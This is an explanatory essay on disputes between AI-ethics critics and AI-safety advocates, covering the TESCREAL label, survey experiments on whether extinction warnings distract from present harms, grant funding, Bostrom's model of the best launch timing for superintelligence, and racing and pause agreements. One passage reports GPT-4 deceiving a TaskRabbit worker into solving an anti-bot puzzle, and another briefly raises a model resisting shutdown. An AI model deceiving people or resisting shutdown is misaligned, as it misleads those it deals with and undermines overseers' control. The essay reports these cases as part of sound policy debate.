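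In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan describes the TESCREAL label as covering a loosely connected group of beliefs and questions whether it tells us anything about the people it is applied to. Bristow and colleagues report a similar complaint, that the term lumps together distinct ideas. A person can donate to malaria charities without wanting to live forever, and someone who hopes to upload her mind may never have thought about the far future.

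The history matters to the question of who should decide what AI is for. A small group with unusual hopes for humanity shouldn't settle that for everyone, whether or not its ideas descend from eugenics. But the history isn't evidence about whether a future model will deceive its developers. Bristow and colleagues also report the reply that preventing catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its supporters believe. Scott Alexander's case for AI safety, for instance, doesn't depend on a theory about the distant future.

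### AlgorithmWatch's position

In its September 2025 position paper, *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*, AlgorithmWatch accepts that long-term risks are serious but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus. Müller and Spielkamp agree that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world. They object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because that limits the discussion to how to align it and leaves citizens no chance to ask whether they want it, who should build it, and under what rules.

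They also think longtermist calculations leave no room for compromise. If preventing extinction is worth trillions of lives, no violation of anyone's rights today can outweigh it. In their view, rights aren't quantities to be weighed against benefits, however large. They conclude that genuine dialogue is impossible while this kind of reasoning dominates.

That fairly describes what strong longtermism can imply, but it applies to only some of the people who worry about extinction. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis, for example, leaves plenty of money for enforcing discrimination law. People who reason this way can negotiate with AlgorithmWatch over budgets.

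In practice, the organisation concentrates on what it can investigate now. It examined how chatbots handled elections in Germany and Switzerland, and found that their safeguards against misinformation did not properly recognise and protect regional candidates. It also studies data centres and the conditions of people who train AI, and develops assessments of how systems affect basic rights.

### Causes and remedies in common

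A company in a rush might release a hiring system without checking whether it rejects women unfairly, or a model without checking whether it helps people make weapons. Bristow and colleagues find that people focused on present harms and people focused on future catastrophe want to address some of the same causes, including competitive pressure and weak accountability, and support many of the same policies. An auditor with the power to examine a model before release could test for both problems.

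Some remedies would address only present harms or only future ones. A limit on the size of new models would do nothing for women whom an existing system has rejected. Disclosing training data would help artists find out whether a company had used their work, but would reveal little about whether the model might resist being shut down. DAIR also objected to limiting the debate to how fast the race towards larger models should go, since companies had chosen to run it for profit.

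Before most of these quarrels, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it was a mistake to see near-term and long-term issues as disconnected. The policies and working relationships that people develop for today's systems could affect how well they handle much more powerful ones. People working on immediate problems could also learn from the forecasts and contingency plans of those working on long-term ones.

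Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and proposed four distinctions to replace the single one between near and long term:

| Distinction | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | today's AI systems | much more advanced ones |
| Impacts | immediate effects on society | effects much further into the future |
| Certainty | well-understood problems | speculative ones |
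| Extremity | harms of every size | mainly the largest harms |

Each is a matter of degree, and a problem can be "near-term" in one respect and "long-term" in another. An unfair system for granting loans uses today's technology, but if it keeps families poor for generations, its effects are long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected both such lasting effects of existing systems and what might happen over the next five to ten years.

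Their distinctions also help show when people are arguing about different questions. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and took it as evidence against Bostrom's warnings. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI being close. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two sides disagreed less about timing than about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already.

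Clearer terms won't make two people agree if one wants to help the worst-off first and the other wants to prevent the largest possible loss. But they may still be able to support the same policy. In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas suggest borrowing the legal idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Sætra and Danaher mention audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI as possible examples.

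Some people have cooperated on these terms. In 2023, Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed a joint statement against AI harms. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* quotes a policy working group that wanted urgent attention for both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon". Bender has been less willing, saying that people who worry about extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms.

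### Is there only so much attention?

Some critics argue that concern about extinction diverts attention and money from present harms. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, pointed out that research funding is limited. People also take cues from each other about what to worry about, so a subject that dominates the news can draw attention away from others.

Concern about future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms only if it takes attention they would otherwise have received. Suppose a parliamentary committee planned ten hearings on AI, all about present harms. If warnings of extinction lead it to give four of them to extinction risk, present harms lose 40% of their time. If the warnings instead lead it to add ten hearings on extinction risk, present harms lose no time. They might even gain attention if members drawn in by the warnings also attend hearings on problems such as wage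 theft. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, suggests that worries about AI usually support each other in this way.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw the public's attention away from present harms. The experiments ran in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing style.

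Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
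| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. They adjusted the P values upwards because, with that many tests, three or four would be expected to fall below 0.05 by luck alone.

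The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In February, the headlines made people slightly more worried about those harms. In June, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

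The May result is the best evidence for the critics. After reading about extinction, people rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect did not recur in a larger sample in June. However, half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so the June experiment doesn't rule out an effect in Britain. The LessWrong post cites the study as proof that the diversion claim "simply is not true", but the study can't support that conclusion. Hoes herself concluded, in a University of Zurich announcement, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

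The ratings also don't measure how people divide limited time among risks, which is the part of the claim that matters most to critics. A participant can rate every risk nine out of ten, but a senator with time for only one has to choose. Reading five headlines once is very different from hearing about extinction for years.

### What happened to policy and money?

An analysis posted on an effective altruism forum in late 2023 looked at what had happened since the warnings that spring. The writer, who worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about extinction, admitted that each piece of evidence was weak.

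In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and even some of the field's sharper critics welcomed parts of it. Members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments could deal better with bias and misinformation. That division of labour may be sensible, but the critics had predicted this sort of agenda.

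The writer also compared Google searches for existential risk with searches for 14 topics and people connected with present harms, after allowing for general interest in AI. For ten of the 14, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. More interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and AI ethics, but with more interest in Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. These figures could easily be misread. If novelists sued an AI company in a week with little news about extinction, searches for copyright would rise while searches for extinction fell, although neither had caused the other.

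Grants to organisations that work on present harms grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

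This is evidence against the fear that funding for present harms would stop immediately. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so those made in August may reflect decisions from before the spring. ChatGPT had also increased interest in AI, and present harms might have received even more money if nobody had mentioned extinction. The analysis couldn't show what the same funders would have done in that case.

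Müller and Spielkamp's evidence has the same gap. They report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research. If that money would otherwise have gone to pandemic prevention or bednets, groups like DAIR lost no funding. Müller and Spielkamp also report that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a staffer with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI, so people worried about catastrophe had access to an important office, but we don't know which subjects he would have taken up without them.

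Comparing AI with the environment doesn't settle the question either. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, yet climate change gets far more attention. One researcher interviewed about this didn't think climate change had been a distraction, because rich countries had mostly got air pollution under control first and poor countries had never stopped paying attention to it. AI companies are producing present harms and possible future ones at the same time, so governments can't deal with the present harms first and the future ones later.

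### Have real incidents changed the argument?

As AI systems cause more documented harm, it becomes harder to dismiss some of the warnings as speculative. But the two sides rarely interpret an incident the same way. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute pointed to a test in which GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep bots out. To someone worried about loss of control, this is an early case of a machine deceiving a person. DAIR would ask who built and prompted the machine, since it holds that responsibility lies with builders and that talk of digital minds hides this. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, such a test makes deception by AI more certain but doesn't make extinction much more certain.

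Harm from chatbots to people in distress is easier to agree on. When the Future of Life Institute defended the pause letter, it mentioned a suicide that followed conversations with a chatbot. In March 2026 the institute, which critics had accused of ignoring real victims, announced that it would work with Florida state agencies on dangerous AI companion apps. The plans include training for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting AI harms.

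It may have had strategic reasons too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They report that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Anyone who wants strict rules for AI therefore has a reason to talk about companion apps, whatever they fear most. Hoes and Gilardi finished their surveys in June 2024, so we can't tell from them whether later incidents have made people more worried about extinction, the companies, or both.

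## Should powerful AI come sooner or later?

Whether speeding up AI counts against a safety project depends on how long people would want to wait for powerful AI. Longtermists would accept a very long delay for a small cut in existential risk, unless something else, such as an engineered pandemic, was likely to destroy humanity first. People alive now can't wait as long, because many of them could die before AI improves medicine.

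In a 2026 paper, Bostrom works out how long those people should be willing to wait. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is safe, while the patient will die without surgery.

### Launch now or never

In the simplest version, people must either launch superintelligence immediately or give it up for good. They have an average of 40 years left without it (L₀) and 1,400 years with it if all goes well (L₁). If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

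(1 − x) × L₁ > L₀

x < 1 − L₀/L₁ = 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Even with a 90% chance of extinction, people could expect to live 140 more years on average, over three times what they can expect now. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that those who survive would live another 1,400 years on average. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

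### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after safety researchers have reduced the risk. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by the same percentage every year, which gives:

best wait = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ (1/40) before the launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. If the formula gives a negative answer, people should launch at once.

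Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, which makes r about 0.105. The best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%. Waiting another year would then remove about two percentage points of risk. But each person would also have about a 2% chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded, so waiting longer would not help.

The recommended wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate speed. With the same starting risk of 50%, people should launch immediately if the risk falls by only 1% a year, because waiting achieves so little. If it falls by 50% a year, they should wait 3.9 years.

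We can adapt the formula for a longtermist by replacing ordinary deaths with the risk of extinction from other causes. Suppose this risk is 0.03% a year, in line with Ord's estimate of 3% per century for engineered pandemics, and that a successful superintelligence would eliminate it. The table assumes that the risk from AI falls by 10% a year.

| Risk of launching today | Best wait if only people alive now count | Best wait if future generations count |
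|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 12 years |
| 5% | none | 27 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 40 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 49 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 54 years |

At a risk of 50%, both groups want to wait, so both should count a month of acceleration as harmful. They disagree once the risk falls below about 19%. Acceleration then helps people alive now, but a longtermist would keep waiting until the risk fell to about 0.3%.

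This also changes Christiano's C, the harm of a month's acceleration relative to the benefit of a month's safety research. Subtracting the benefit of earlier medicine to people alive now lowers his figure from 10 to about 8 if the risk is 50%, and to about −34 if the risk is 5%.

### What changes the best date?

Bostrom adds three complications, one at a time. The table shows the wait that is best for people alive now, again assuming the risk falls by 10% a year.

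| What the model includes | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Also discounts the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also makes life twice as good after a successful launch | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also values extra years less in a long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

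Discounting makes the distant centuries of a 1,400-year life count for less, so people have less reason to hurry. If life would become much better, though, discounting can have the opposite effect, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. The last row takes into account people's caution about risking their lives. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately.

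Medical progress without superintelligence would justify a longer wait. If people expected deaths from ageing to fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would put them at less risk than waiting ten years does today. If weaker AI systems made war or biological attacks more likely, waiting would become more dangerous.

The best date also differs from person to person. An 85-year-old with cancer has more reason to want an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off would probably favour an earlier date, because people who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose and less time to wait. Someone who thinks 70 years is a full life would favour a later date, since a failed launch could take those years from the young. Bostrom doubts this view, partly because people over 80 often value extra time highly. In one study of hospital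 patients in that age group, over two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have built the dangerous system, when researchers can test it directly and use it to help with their work. In his example, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% or 10% a year after that. The risk falls by nearly half over the first 16 months.

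He therefore often finds that the best plan is a short pause between building the system and fully deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. The best pause is about four months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and three years if it is 80%. If people could also build the system sooner, at a starting risk of 20% they should build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

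This would be good news for safety researchers who speed up AI, but only if developers then pause. With a starting risk of 50%, a person alive today has about a 73% chance of living to see a successful launch if developers skip the five years and then pause for about four. If competition limits the pause to three months, the chance falls to 63%, which is lower than the 69% chance with the same pause and no acceleration.

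Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead time for safety work, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks today's leads last only a few months, and it is unclear who is ahead.

Developers would also learn from testing during a pause. In one version of the model, a system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails 30% of its tests, and developers decide after each test whether to launch. In the five-year example, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another case, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. People are better off in both cases, as long as developers act on the results.

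### Objections to counting only the living

Bostrom told commenters on LessWrong that he would not endorse this perspective all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like one party in a parliament, and so worth studying separately.

Haggstrom calls the paper's statement of its limits a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while still promoting it. He points out that in the paper, launching immediately is sometimes the best choice even with a 95% chance of extinction. This holds only if safety never improves and people value distant years as much as the coming year. With a 3% discount rate, never launching would be better.

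Haggstrom's objection about consent applies at much lower risks too. He thinks developers should get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Haggstrom expects most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient can decide for herself and still want someone to work out the odds. That defends doing the calculation, but leaves open who should decide for eight billion people who disagree.

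One LessWrong commenter compared the paper's perspective to that of someone who would kill others to avoid dying. The commenter also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. If people in 1700 had found a potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing everyone, drinking it would have been the right choice under the simplest model, and we would probably not exist.

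Another participant replied that most people care mainly about themselves and their living relatives, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not judge extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. Bostrom agreed that governments spend far more on today's citizens than on future ones. But as the first commenter said, caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. Someone who gives future generations even a modest separate weight would want to wait longer than the paper suggests, though perhaps not the 49 years in the table above.

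### Does speed leave less time for safety?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing to build AI that matches the best humans at every mental task is against a country's own interests. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them, so they know less about safety when they reach any given level.

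The usual reply is that alignment research needs stronger AI systems, both to study and to use as assistants. This is a good reason to expect each month of research to produce more progress later on. But faster development still leaves fewer months for research at each level of capability.

A single safety project that speeds up AI may take little time away from other safety researchers. If it shortens a five-year path to powerful AI by one month, spread evenly, they lose about 1.7% of their time at each level of AI capability. The project still improves safety overall if it adds more than they would have achieved in that time.

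Racing also makes some safety research less useful. A test showing that a model is too dangerous to release does little good if the company would lose too much ground to its rivals by holding it back. Solving alignment wouldn't remove every risk either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a country might attack a rival to stop it from being first to build AI that gives it a decisive advantage, or that AI could make nuclear war more likely by locating hidden weapons. Diplomats need time to prevent such conflicts, and better machine learning won't always speed up their negotiations.

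People who favour racing often describe the situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race between two countries would be worse for both than this description suggests. They don't settle what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they argue that a country can influence its rival through agreements and deterrence.

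### Who wants to slow down?

In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI development. By September 2026, even Dario Amodei, who heads the leading AI company Anthropic, wanted slower capability gains, which he argued could allow an extra year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing. Haggstrom had criticised him for an essay earlier that year, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which Amodei insisted on pushing capabilities forward.

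*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes several ways to slow AI development proposed by the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. Governments could pause work on frontier capabilities, or reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research. They could make companies use models at least nine months old for AI research. Or they could limit each company to a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

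Industry's main objection to slowing down is that a company that does so could lose its lead to a competitor. Governments worry about losing to other countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the US government's AI Action Plan called it imperative for America and its allies to win the race.

Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when a pause would help more. It could move development into military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent when it was meant to be temporary. It could create an overhang, like the one Christiano expected from holding back RLHF. Bostrom acknowledges that a campaign for a pause could do good even if it failed, for example by attracting money for safety research.

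### Can governments limit both danger and delay?

Gan asks whether a government could promise to limit both the monthly risk and how late AI arrives. The analysis starts from the AI Futures Project scenario also used in Gan's model of racing companies, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan limits the risk to about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and allows no stage of development to arrive more than a year late.

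Without any safety research, running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so they would need at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the danger limit and the 30-month deadline.

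These figures can help us estimate when a safety project is worth doing even if it speeds up AI development somewhat. Suppose a project makes all safety research 10% more productive but shortens the 18 months to 17. Researchers then have 29 months instead of 30, but both promises become easier to keep because the minimum productivity required still falls from 0.57 to about 0.54 of what Gan assumes.

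Gan also tests a policy that might keep them. A company does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so this takes 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and it spends the rest on safety. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, even if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as assumed. But customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

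This policy puts the pause at the beginning, while Bostrom puts it at the end. Gan's timing works well on the assumption that safety knowledge gained from early systems protects people from all later ones. If researchers can learn the most important lessons only from the final system, Bostrom's timing is better. Gan also assumes that companies obey the rules and that the danger ends once the final model is complete. Surveys of AI researchers have produced median estimates of 5% to 10%, far below the scenario's 75%.

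In Gan's model of competing companies, one more month of development would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If there were no prize for finishing first, a company would accept the delay even if it reduced the danger by only about a tenth as much. But each company wants the prize, so they race. A slower pace helps in this model only because safety research continues. Without that research, people would spend longer exposed to dangerous systems.

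### How long could rival countries hold back?

A national speed limit doesn't bind foreign developers. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country whose rival is six months behind. If the leader stopped, the rival would need 12 months to catch up, because it gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries and has less to copy as it gets closer. If the rival keeps racing, a limit on monthly risk in the leading country can raise the risk for the world, because the leader slows down most near the end and the rival draws level when AI is most dangerous.

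If both countries pause, each can still gain by secretly continuing. Both keep acquiring chips during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheater could catch up. After two years, catching up would take 5.7 months instead of 12. Inspectors would have to find violations sooner, and eventually the inspections would cost more than the agreement was worth to one of the countries.

| Terms of the agreement | How long both countries have reason to keep it |
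|---|---|
| Basic agreement | 18.9 months |
| Both also do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Basic agreement, with monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 months |
| Basic agreement, with monitoring at twice the cost | not at all |

These dates depend on assumptions about how much each country values safety and power, so they aren't forecasts. But they show why a long pause needs more than a promise to stop. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, almost twice as long as the longest agreement in the table would last.
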